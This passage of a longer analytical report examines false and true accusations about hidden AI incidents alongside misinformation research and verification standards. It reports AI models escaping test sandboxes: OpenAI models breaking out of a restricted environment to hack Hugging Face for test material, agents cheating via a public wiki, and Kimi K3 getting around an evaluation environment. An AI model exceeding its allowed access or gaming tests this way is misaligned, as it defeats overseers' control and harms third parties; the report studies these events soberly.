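The 46-fold rise in watchlist addresses is less suspicious than it looks. If both sets of figures are shares of all completions, about 1 address in 8 was on the watchlist before the change and 1 in 4 afterwards. Most of the rise came from the model writing many more addresses of every kind, as one would expect when it has to complete a download command. An Alibaba host was the most common, but Cornelißen notes that the addresses also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. Franzen adds that tests that supply such cues cannot show how often the model would contact these servers on its own. Cohere says that the original upload attempt happened without such cues.

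#### Competing explanations

Most of the outside specialists Franzen quotes thought Cohere had overstated its finding. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, called it overblown and guessed that the upload was a leftover from training. Developers train agents in simulated workplaces. If Alibaba's simulations used the company's own cloud storage, the model might occasionally repeat an upload command it had learned there. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model that produced an address from Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

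Others suggested that the model was trying out the attack to see what traces to look for. A security specialist who posts as Kostas thought such a test unnecessary and possibly unsafe, but not necessarily malicious. The explanation fits only partly, because the rule was supposed to detect a script being downloaded and then run, but the model attempted an upload.

The bucket may never have existed. After Cohere's announcement, a user on X and then Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, tried to reach it and received an error indicating that it did not exist. If it was also missing during the test, it could not have collected any data, which would fit a leftover or invented address better than a working spying operation. But its owner could have deleted it after the test, and Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it.

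Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI". In the same post, according to Cornelißen, it called on governments to set requirements for where models come from. A commercial motive is not evidence that Cohere invented the incident. After critics objected, Cohere released the model's output and a script for repeating the completion tests. But the published record ends before the result of the upload command, and the script only makes the model continue a text without running any commands. Cohere also published no comparison with other companies' models or its own, so its report does not show whether Qwen is unusual.

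Cohere said it could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or a residue of training. Reporters first asked Alibaba for comment outside business hours, when it was unavailable, and by 27 October it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register. One day of silence is very weak evidence that Alibaba intended the behaviour. In mid-November, *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) still described every proposed cause as a guess.

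The claim is therefore unresolved. Cohere's record is fairly good evidence that the model attempted an upload, but there is no direct evidence that anyone designed it to do so. Repeating the test independently and testing other models would help narrow down the cause. Meanwhile, people who run Qwen can follow Cornelißen's recommendation to block agents from every internet address the agents don't need, which protects against both deliberate and accidental leaks. This takes little effort and doesn't assume wrongdoing, so it requires much less evidence than a ban on Chinese models would.

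### Breaches that turned out to be real

In July 2026, Hugging Face accurately reported that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems. Someone who had followed the drone, Moltbook and NSA stories might have wrongly dismissed the report. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. This was a sensible guess, but it was not enough to accuse any particular company.

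On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, gives the company's explanation. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment with limited internet access. The models used a lot of computing power to find a way to the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get material that might help them complete the test. They included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

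The outline closely resembles Hamilton's story. In both, a limit set by people stood between an AI system and its goal, so the system got past it. Sceptics were right in 2023 that the Air Force had not run such a test, but that case was far too little evidence to conclude that AI systems do such things only in thought experiments. The same applies to the Moltbook panic. A few months later, OpenAI's agents really were using a public website, the German programming wiki, to help one another cheat.

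The Hugging Face story differed from the earlier ones mainly in the quality of its evidence. Hugging Face had examined an intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI could compare that account with its own records. A sceptic who asked for such records would have rejected the drone story and accepted the Hugging Face one, but dismissing all dramatic claims about AI would have meant being wrong about Hugging Face until OpenAI confessed.

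An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a reporter had heard a rumour of the breach in July and asked ministers about it, the ministers could have denied it in good faith. Even a sceptic who asked for evidence could therefore have wrongly dismissed the rumour for months.

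## How a false accusation could mislead or provoke a rival state

None of the debunked AI stories led one government to act against another. False reports about missiles and radiation have been riskier because they spread while armies were already fighting.

### A missile in Poland

On 15 November 2022, as Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine's energy system, an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. Responsible Statecraft's *How a lightly-sourced AP story almost set off World War III* (2022) gives a timeline of the news reports that followed, in Washington time. Shortly after 1 p.m., Polish media reported that rockets had landed in the village. Some analysts thought the debris in the first pictures came from an S-300, a Soviet-era air defence system that Ukraine still used. At about 2 p.m., the Associated Press (AP), citing one unnamed American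 intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people.

Poland belongs to NATO, whose members agree under Article 5 of its treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Within half an hour, a Ukrainian member of parliament tweeted "Article 5". At 2:46 Slovakia's defence minister wrote that he would coordinate a response with allies. A Pentagon spokesman said he could not confirm the report but promised to protect every inch of NATO territory. At about 3:30 Anders Åslund of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cited that promise, asked President Biden whether he was going to bomb Russia, and proposed destroying its Black Sea fleet.

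Other news organisations made the claim look better supported than it was. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, Reuters repeated the alert, and Fox News cited its own "senior U.S. official", who may have been the same source. A CBS reporter said on air that the missiles could have been Russian or Ukrainian, but the network's tweet of his report called them Russian. Russia denied responsibility. Ukraine's foreign minister dismissed the idea of a stray Ukrainian missile as a conspiracy theory, though that idea was probably correct.

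Near midnight AP reported that three American officials now thought Ukrainian forces had fired the missile at an incoming Russian one. AP withdrew its original story the next afternoon. Associated Press' *Correction* (2022) describes the missiles as Russian-made and most likely fired by Ukraine in its own defence. AP's policy requires an anonymous source to be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A senior intelligence official would seem to meet that standard but could still be mistaken.

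NATO had better evidence than the news alert provided. At a press conference on 16 November, its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the alliance watched the area around the clock and that the missile did not have the characteristics of an attack. NATO also had no sign that Russia was preparing to attack a member. Stoltenberg and Poland's president had agreed the previous night to wait for the investigation, and no member requested even the formal consultations that Article 4 allows.

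The claim that the story "almost" started a world war is therefore too strong. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for military restraint, and the loudest calls for retaliation came from people who did not command NATO forces. But NATO could check the accusation against its own tracking data within hours. Other governments would have no comparable data if someone accused a state of hiding an AI incident.

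### Radiation at Kirana Hills

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On the last night India bombed the air base at Sargodha, about 10 kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear weapons. Social media users soon claimed that India had hit the storage site and released radiation.

India TV (2025) reported that they pointed to recent earthquakes in Pakistan. The Federal's *Indian army denies targeting Pakistans nuclear facility at Kirana Hills* says they also pointed to American and Egyptian military aircraft that hobbyists reported seeing in Pakistani airspace. Defence Security Asia's *Kirana Hills Mystery* describes speculation that the Egyptian plane was carrying boron to deal with the leak, but a flight log does not show a plane's cargo. Boron absorbs neutrons, so it can help stop the chain reaction in a reactor, but it would not contain radioactive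 material scattered from a bombed store.

Other evidence for a radiation leak at Kirana Hills was fake. Naik (2025), in *Kirana Hills in Pakistan explodes during Operation Sindoor leading to radiation leak?*, traced a video of the supposed explosion to Yemen in 2015. A "Radiological Safety Bulletin" attributed to Pakistan's government reported a leak, but Alphonso (2025), in *Fake Letter Claims Radiation Leak In Pakistan*, found at least 17 misspelt words, an invalid email address and a department that did not exist. The letter blamed a mechanical failure involving an industrial testing capsule, so it would not have supported the rumour even if it had been genuine. The person who posted it added the connection to Kirana Hills. NewsMeter's *Radiation hazard at Beas facility?* reported on a forged Indian notice claiming that a leak had followed a Pakistani strike on Beas, so people on either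 side could find a document that appeared to support what they hoped was true.

According to The Wire, the International Atomic Energy Agency said that, based on the information available to it, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan". A small leak inside a military site might not reach any instrument the agency could consult. But nobody had reported an unusual radiation reading, whereas many countries had measured ruthenium in 2017.

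An Indian air marshal, A.K. Bharti, had also denied on 12 May that India had hit the hills. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), written by Christopher Clary that month, found minimal evidence of a strike, but the denial now looks doubtful. In July the open-source analyst Damien Symon published a satellite image that he said showed the point of impact, according to Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025). On 25 August 2026 Anil Chauhan, India's military chief during the conflict, said in a lecture that India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, to hunt for radars around Sargodha. He said that one must have run out of time and come down on a hill, The Week (2026) reported. Pakistan rejected his explanation.

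Chauhan inferred what had happened and gave no record of the drone's flight. But he otherwise kept largely to the official Indian account, according to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, so he had little reason to invent a stray hit. If he is right, something did strike the hills, but India did not aim at the nuclear store, and there is still no evidence of a leak. Anyone who accepted or rejected all three claims together would then have been wrong.

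### Haste and arms races

The same conflict shows how false statements can make a crisis worse. Pakistan denied sending drones into India on the night of 7 May, so when India retaliated the next morning, the Pakistani public saw the attack as unprovoked. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman alleged that India had fired six missiles that landed on India's own territory. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing ballistic missiles itself, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack.

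A false accusation about AI could provoke a hasty response, although this is conjecture. The danger would be greatest between detecting an attack and finding out who was behind it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the company announced this the following week, according to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. If the victim had been a power grid and officials had suspected China, they might have faced a week of pressure to retaliate against the wrong country.

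A government could also race to match a capability that its rival does not have. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s and called for more missiles, but in September 1961 a US National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 long-range launchers. The double-agent operation that fed Moscow stories of a secret American biological weapons programme may have had a similar effect on Soviet officials.

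For AI, the evidence shows only that rivals pay attention to each other's capabilities. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could endanger Chinese infrastructure. Mythos is good at hacking, so Chen had reason to worry without any rumour. But an official who believed that it had broken into the NSA from outside would overestimate the capabilities China had to match.

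### The dispute over copied models

In 2026 the United States repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes an April memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. He alleged that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to distil American models on a huge scale, that is, to train their own models on the American models' answers.

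The accusations became more specific in July, when Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot, a Beijing company, had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Anthropic had already linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if the company had also trained the model on Claude's answers.

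On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies, listed the models each had targeted, and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The charge against the government is therefore more tentative than the charges against the companies, but headlines about China stealing AI can easily omit that distinction.

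China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also called distillation common practice and said American companies had distilled Chinese models. This defends the practice but does not establish what the six companies did. The foreign ministry's reply did not address the individual allegations either, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out.

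China answered with general principles and did not contest the dates in the accusation, which outsiders could have checked. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, one of the six, had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The charge could still be true, because DeepSeek may have used the models later than the agencies stated.

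An accused company may have good reasons not to answer fully. To show what it had trained a model on, Moonshot would have to reveal data and methods that its competitors want. American agencies might have to reveal their sources to prove what happened inside Moonshot. An innocent state accused of hiding an AI incident could face the same problem if the relevant records described military systems or security weaknesses. A false accusation could plausibly persist this way. The distillation dispute is not clear evidence of this, though, since China may have avoided the details of the accusation because they were correct.

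One accusation can also make another easier to believe. Alibaba was among the six companies, which may have made people more willing to believe the later claim about its Qwen model. But copying American models and collecting users' data are different acts, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

Despite the threats, China said it still wanted professional discussions and noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. The exchange worsened relations but left open the channel officials would need to ask about a suspected incident.

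### Disclosures that look like advertising

When a company discloses an incident, others may treat the disclosure as marketing. On 9 August 2026 Xinhua, China's state news agency, published *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"*, about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Xinhua reported the events accurately, then asked whether the companies had disclosed them partly for commercial hype. The critics it cited were Western. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Xinhua also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos.

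The suspicion is reasonable, since a frightening model sounds powerful, but it justifies checking a disclosure rather than dismissing it. Hugging Face had found the break-in before OpenAI admitted to it. Xinhua did not dismiss the incidents and ended by calling for stronger safety rules. Chinese models can misbehave in similar ways. That August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

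Companies that expect to be accused of hype or recklessness may disclose less, just as governments that fear travel bans may underreport outbreaks. For AI, this is still conjecture. Google disclosed a similar intrusion in September, even after Xinhua's commentary. A Chinese company under threat of American sanctions might have more reason to hide an escape, but there is no public evidence that any has done so.

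### Disbelief after false alarms

The best evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

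The study measured casualties, not what people thought when they heard a siren, so an unmeasured difference between areas could explain part of the result. Survey results are less worrying. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. But people's survey answers can differ from what they do in an emergency.

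Applying either result to AI takes some guesswork. One agency issues tornado warnings, so people can learn how reliable it is. Claims about AI come from companies, researchers, officials and anonymous accounts. A false claim from one source is a poor reason to doubt another, though people may doubt it anyway.

### Planted evidence

A third party can also try to direct blame at the wrong state. In February 2018 malicious software later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled software by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had copied a hidden header from Lazarus's software. Such a header records the tools used to build a program, but the rest of the code showed that the attackers had used different ones. In October 2020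 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Someone could leave similar false clues in an AI incident, for example by using a rival country's open-weight model.

### How much proof an action needs

Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true. Suppose that acting on a false accusation costs *F*, and that failing to act on a true one costs *M*. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is better when

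*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The rule for outbreak rumours was slightly different because a phone call takes the same effort whether or not the rumour is true. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the two rules give almost the same answer.

A government might privately ask a rival government about a suspected AI incident. If the suspicion is wrong, asking wastes some staff time and causes irritation, say 1 unit of harm. If it is right, not asking might lead to 500 units of harm, because the incident could spread. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%.

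Sanctions need much more proof than a query. Suppose that sanctioning an innocent country's AI companies does 300 units of harm, including retaliation and lost access to useful products. Hugging Face, for example, analysed the break-in with a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, after the safeguards on American models blocked its work. As Sherman points out, a ban on Chinese models would have denied it that tool. Suppose also that failing to sanction a guilty country does 100 units of harm. This figure is lower than the one for the query because it includes only the extra harm that sanctions would prevent after a government had asked questions and protected its own systems. The threshold is then 300/400, or 75%.

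The numbers are invented, but they show how much the thresholds can differ. An 8% chance that an alarm is real, as with the single-check alarms in the first worked example, is easily enough to justify the query. The sanctions are not justified even at 62%, the chance that an alarm is real after it has passed two independent checks.

The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who exaggerates the harm from a miss can justify acting on little evidence. For sanctions, raising that harm from 100 units to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 75% to 23%. Åslund argued this way in 2022. He treated NATO's credibility as at stake, which made doing nothing seem disastrous even though nobody had established who fired the missile.

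The rule also assumes that a government must decide immediately. Often it can wait for better evidence, in which case it should weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistake. NATO's members waited overnight, and by morning American officials had concluded that the missile was probably Ukrainian.

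## Why false claims outlast their retraction

The FBI questioned Abdulrahman Alharbi, a Saudi man, about the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 and cleared him within 24 hours. Many social media users kept saying he was responsible. Some probably never heard that the FBI had cleared him, because a correction often reaches far fewer people than the claim, as happened with the false earthquake alert for Tel Aviv. But psychologists have found that false claims also still affect the reasoning of people who have read and accepted the correction and can repeat it. They call this the *continued influence effect*.

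### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, named the effect in 1994, according to Ecker (2010). They had adapted earlier researchers' story about a fire at a stationery warehouse, and many later experiments use it too. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), an early report, describes the procedure.

Students read 13 short messages about the fire. In the fourth, a fire captain suggests that it began with a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth, a police investigator reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In the eleventh, the same investigator writes that the closet had been empty. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answer questions about facts in the story and questions that require inference,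 such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A scorer counts the answers that rely on the paint and gas or blame careless storage.

Students who never saw the correction gave an average of 3.88 such answers, and those who saw it gave 3.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction. A third group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 such answers. The students therefore used the false claim because it explained the fire, not merely because they had paint and gas in mind.

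Across all three groups, about 65% of the students referred to the materials at least once as though they had been involved in the fire, but only 13% named them when asked directly what had caused it. A person can drop an accusation when asked about it and still rely on it to answer other questions.

### A plane crash and a war

Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Joe Apai (2011) used a story closer to a suspected attack. In three experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Piecing Together the Flight 370 Narrative*, participants read about a plane crash that early reports blamed on either terrorists or bad weather. Some then read only that this cause was not to blame, while others also read that investigators had found a faulty fuel tank. Those who learned about the fuel tank gave up the first explanation more readily. The terrorist version upset readers more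 but was no harder to correct. The researchers aimed for the mild emotions that a news report produces, so the result may not apply to people who fear for their own lives or have lost relatives.

*Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, 2005) studied real retractions. In April and May 2003, the researchers gave a questionnaire about the Iraq War to 872 people at universities in Germany (412), the United States (302) and Australia (158). The questionnaire included true events, invented events and four reports that officials or the media had later corrected, such as the claim that Iraqi forces had executed prisoners of war.

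Among people who remembered a false report and knew about its correction, the 62 Americans still rated the reports as true on average, while the 50 Germans rated them as false. The 29 Australians leaned towards false, but the group was too small for a clear result. In the full sample, 34% of the Americans, 17% of the Australians and 5% of the Germans wrongly remembered that someone had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

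Lewandowsky and colleagues attributed the difference to suspicion. People who doubted that the war was about destroying such weapons took more notice of corrections, whichever country they lived in. Opposition to the war might also explain the difference, because all four corrected reports suited the American-led coalition. Besides the executions, they described the capture of an Iraqi general, the surrender of a whole division and an uprising against the ruling party. An opponent of the war would have been glad to drop them. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed some retracted reports that embarrassed the coalition.

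In a later study, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues found that people's attitudes affected how much they relied on a claim but not how they processed its retraction. This suggests that some of the national difference in 2003 came from how much the reports appealed to people in each country before they were retracted.

### Two explanations

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect, which can both be true. According to the first, readers build a mental model of what happened and why. Removing a cause leaves a gap in the model, so they revise it only partly. According to the second, the claim and its correction both stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. Someone who doesn't make that effort uses the claim without checking it.

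The model account explains why the plane-crash readers did better when they could blame a fuel tank. The memory account fits evidence that familiar claims are harder to correct and that people rely on them more when they remember the correction poorly.

People can keep relying on a false claim even when it is corrected before they have drawn conclusions from it. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested this with 64 students. One group read the correction immediately after a false claim about careless storage, before any message about smoke or explosions, and another read it six messages later. Students gave an average of 4.0 answers based on careless storage after the early correction, 3.5 after the late correction, and 1.3 if they had never read the claim. The early-correction group must have gone back to a claim they already knew was false to explain the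 explosions.

That result doesn't separate the two accounts, because readers might have been patching a mental model of the event or recalling the claim without its correction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate them. In it, 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. One source claimed that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and another retracted the claim. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading each statement, and others only afterwards. Questions after the claim and after the retraction measured how far readers relied on the claim to make sense of events.

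The sources' credibility mattered only for people who knew it while reading, although everyone knew it by the time they made their final judgments. Among those who knew it while reading, a credible accuser strengthened the false claim's influence and a credible retractor weakened it, largely by changing the reader's mental model of the event. If the problem lay only in recalling the right statement later, credibility should have mattered in both groups. The difference between the groups is good evidence that incomplete revision of the model is part of the cause. Hey and colleagues also found some effects that the model account could not explain alone, so memory failures may still contribute.

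### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses reached very different estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections reduced belief substantially, but the remaining influence was large, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining correlation of 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two analyses used different sets of experiments, and the size of the effect varies a great deal from one story to another.

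Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found that people continued to rely on a retracted claim as usual in the warehouse fire story, but much less in a new story about a van crash that had the same structure. The fire story may be unusually good at producing this effect, in which case researchers who rely on it will overestimate how much false claims persist after retraction in general.

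There now seems to be little risk that a correction will backfire by making the false claim more familiar, as psychologists once feared. Ecker (2020) reported substantial evidence against this backfire effect, and *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) notes that other researchers have failed to reproduce it.

In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues tested people who first encountered a false claim in its correction. The correction did not make them rely on the claim, either immediately or a week later. Evidence was mixed on whether corrections backfired among people with reason to distrust them, which matters when the correction comes from a government that people already suspect of lying.

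### What improves a correction

The best-supported remedy is to supply the true cause. In their second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert compared a bare denial with one followed by evidence of arson:

| What the students read | Answers based on paint and gas or carelessness | Answers based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 |
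| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

Denying the claim about paint and gas barely changed the students' explanations by itself. When students also read evidence of arson, their explanations came close to those of people who had never read about paint and gas, but they still mentioned the materials directly about 3.3 times each, compared with 0.3 for students who had read only about arson. Similarly, corrections overtook the accusation against Sunil Tripathi on Twitter only as the real suspects' names spread.

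The advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the experiment online with 78 people. This time the bare denial worked, and adding the arson evidence was not clearly better. With only 21 and 25 people in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

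Explaining how an error arose seems to add little to a correction. In the 2022 study, Connor Desai and Reimers showed 365 Americans the warehouse fire story as a series of tweets. Some read only that the claim was false, while others were also told that it had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced reliance on the claim, but there was no evidence that either explanation reduced it further, and a second experiment gave the same result. Admitting that a story was invented, as Russia's intelligence chief did about the AIDS campaign, may therefore do less to weaken belief in it than one would expect. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Iraq results, unless suspicion helps mainly when people have it before they hear the claim.

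Who issues the correction matters more. In the Hey experiment, retractions from credible sources worked better, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error. Readers have good reason to consider the source. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has hidden an accident. A source that is right 80% of the time reports that it has, which raises the chance to 31%. If an equally reliable, independent source denies the report, the chance returns to 10%. If the denial comes from a source that is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 23%. Outside the laboratory, some people who seem stubborn may therefore be responding sensibly to a weak correction. This explanation does not apply to the warehouse students, because the investigator had withdrawn his own report.

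Corrections should repeat the false claim clearly enough for readers to know what is wrong. Lombrozo, discussing an experiment by Ecker and two colleagues, explains that restating the claim can be useful. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* reports that more detailed explanations of why a belief was wrong changed people's minds for longer.

AI systems can provide that detail for each reader separately. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot, which answered their particular reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. The study tested long-held beliefs, so its results may not apply to fresh accusations in a crisis. The method would also be awkward for an AI company accused of hiding an incident, because its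 own model would be writing the rebuttal.

### From readers to governments

Most of this research follows individuals, often students, for an hour or a few weeks. The participants read about events in which they had no stake, and they did not have to make any decisions. Applying the results to governments is an inference, and there are reasons to expect that retracted claims could influence governments either more or less than they influenced the participants.

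An intelligence agency can keep records of what it has withdrawn and assign someone to argue against a conclusion. But its reports pass through many hands, and a minister may read a summary written before the correction. Officials may also have reasons to keep a discredited claim alive. For example, faulty memory is not the most likely reason that the Reagan administration kept repeating the yellow rain charge. The continued influence effect does not cover officials who knowingly repeat a useful falsehood.

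The experiments are most relevant to officials who sincerely accept a correction. The students rarely defended the false claim outright, but they used it to answer other questions. Similarly, a minister might accept that a rival state did not cause an incident, but count it as part of a pattern when the next one occurs. Even for individuals, studies conflict on whether a retracted accusation still affects people's impressions of the accused. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reviews these studies and suggests that it may do so only when it fits with everything else people have heard about that person. If that holds for states, a retracted accusation would do the most lasting damage to a government that already has a record of concealment.

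### When nobody knows the true cause

Someone who withdraws an accusation often has no better explanation to offer. This is less of a problem for false alarms, because only the signal needs explaining and its ordinary cause is often easy to find, as it was for the sulphur dioxide map of Wuhan. In a misattribution the event was real, so people will want another explanation for it once the accusation is withdrawn.

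Naming the next most plausible suspect to fill the gap left by a retraction risks replacing one false claim with another. The students in the laboratory experiments accepted the arson evidence without being able to check it, and a false alternative would presumably have worked just as well. The Soviet story about contaminated meat offered a complete but false explanation of the deaths in Sverdlovsk. An honest accuser can instead list the causes that remain possible and the evidence that would decide between them, although none of these experiments tested whether an open list fills the gap.

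*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on a retracted claim if they had first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect. A general reminder that the media don't always check their facts had a smaller effect. The Hey experiment also suggests that doubts about a source should appear alongside the claim, since readers who learned about the source's credibility afterwards did not adjust for it. Including "one anonymous official, not yet confirmed" in the first sentence of an accusation is therefore likely to help more than adding it the next day.

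Waiting for evidence before naming a culprit avoids the problem. Hugging Face did this after the July 2026 break-in, so it had no accusation to withdraw when OpenAI came forward.

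## Standards for verifying a claim of a hidden event

Hugging Face could wait because the evidence of the break-in was in its own systems. Outsiders usually depend on public material that others can delete. They have to save it, test it and decide how firmly to state a conclusion. Human rights investigators and intelligence agencies have written standards for this work, and most also make sense for AI incidents.

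### The written standards

The most detailed standard for public material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. OHCHR published the final version in 2022. The protocol is mainly for investigators who may have to prove a crime in court.

Under the Protocol, investigators first write down what they want to find out, what they know and what they are assuming. They choose search terms that fit more than one theory of the case, consider what would count in the suspect's favour, and record the searches that led to useful material. If the contractors who studied phones at the Wuhan laboratory had written down what would count against an accident, they might have taken more notice of the lack of phone activity in spring 2019.

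To save a web page, investigators record its address, its underlying code and a dated image of the whole page. The Protocol treats these three items as the minimum for a court. It also recommends saving any video, the surrounding comments, the name of the person who collected the material, and the metadata, which describe when and how someone made a file. Investigators then compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone can later check that the file has not changed. A matching hash does not show that the video was genuine when investigators saved it.

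Investigators keep the original file untouched, work on copies, and log everyone who has held the file, a record called the chain of custody. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the International Criminal Court requires this record in chronological order, along with the identity of the source. At Douma, the OPCW had to reconstruct the chain of custody for a key concrete sample, which made the sample less convincing.

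Under the Protocol, investigators also look at a poster's earlier posts, income and affiliations, and at how soon after the event the person wrote. They check for circular reporting, in which several accounts repeat one original. The Protocol warns that untrained people often make mistakes when identifying someone from an image, as Reddit users did in Boston.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets rules for how American intelligence agencies reason and how they word their conclusions. According to NIU, the agencies' university, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty. *IC Analytic Standards* dates the first version of the rules to 2007 and the latest revision to June 2023.

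ICD 203 gives fixed meanings to words for likelihood. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is rated separately and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. For example, someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An official who concluded from one early report that the missile in Poland was probably Russian should have had low confidence. Agencies must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

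Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, name developments that would change their judgment, and explain any change from an earlier judgment. Outsiders can seldom check whether an agency has done this, since most of its reports are secret.

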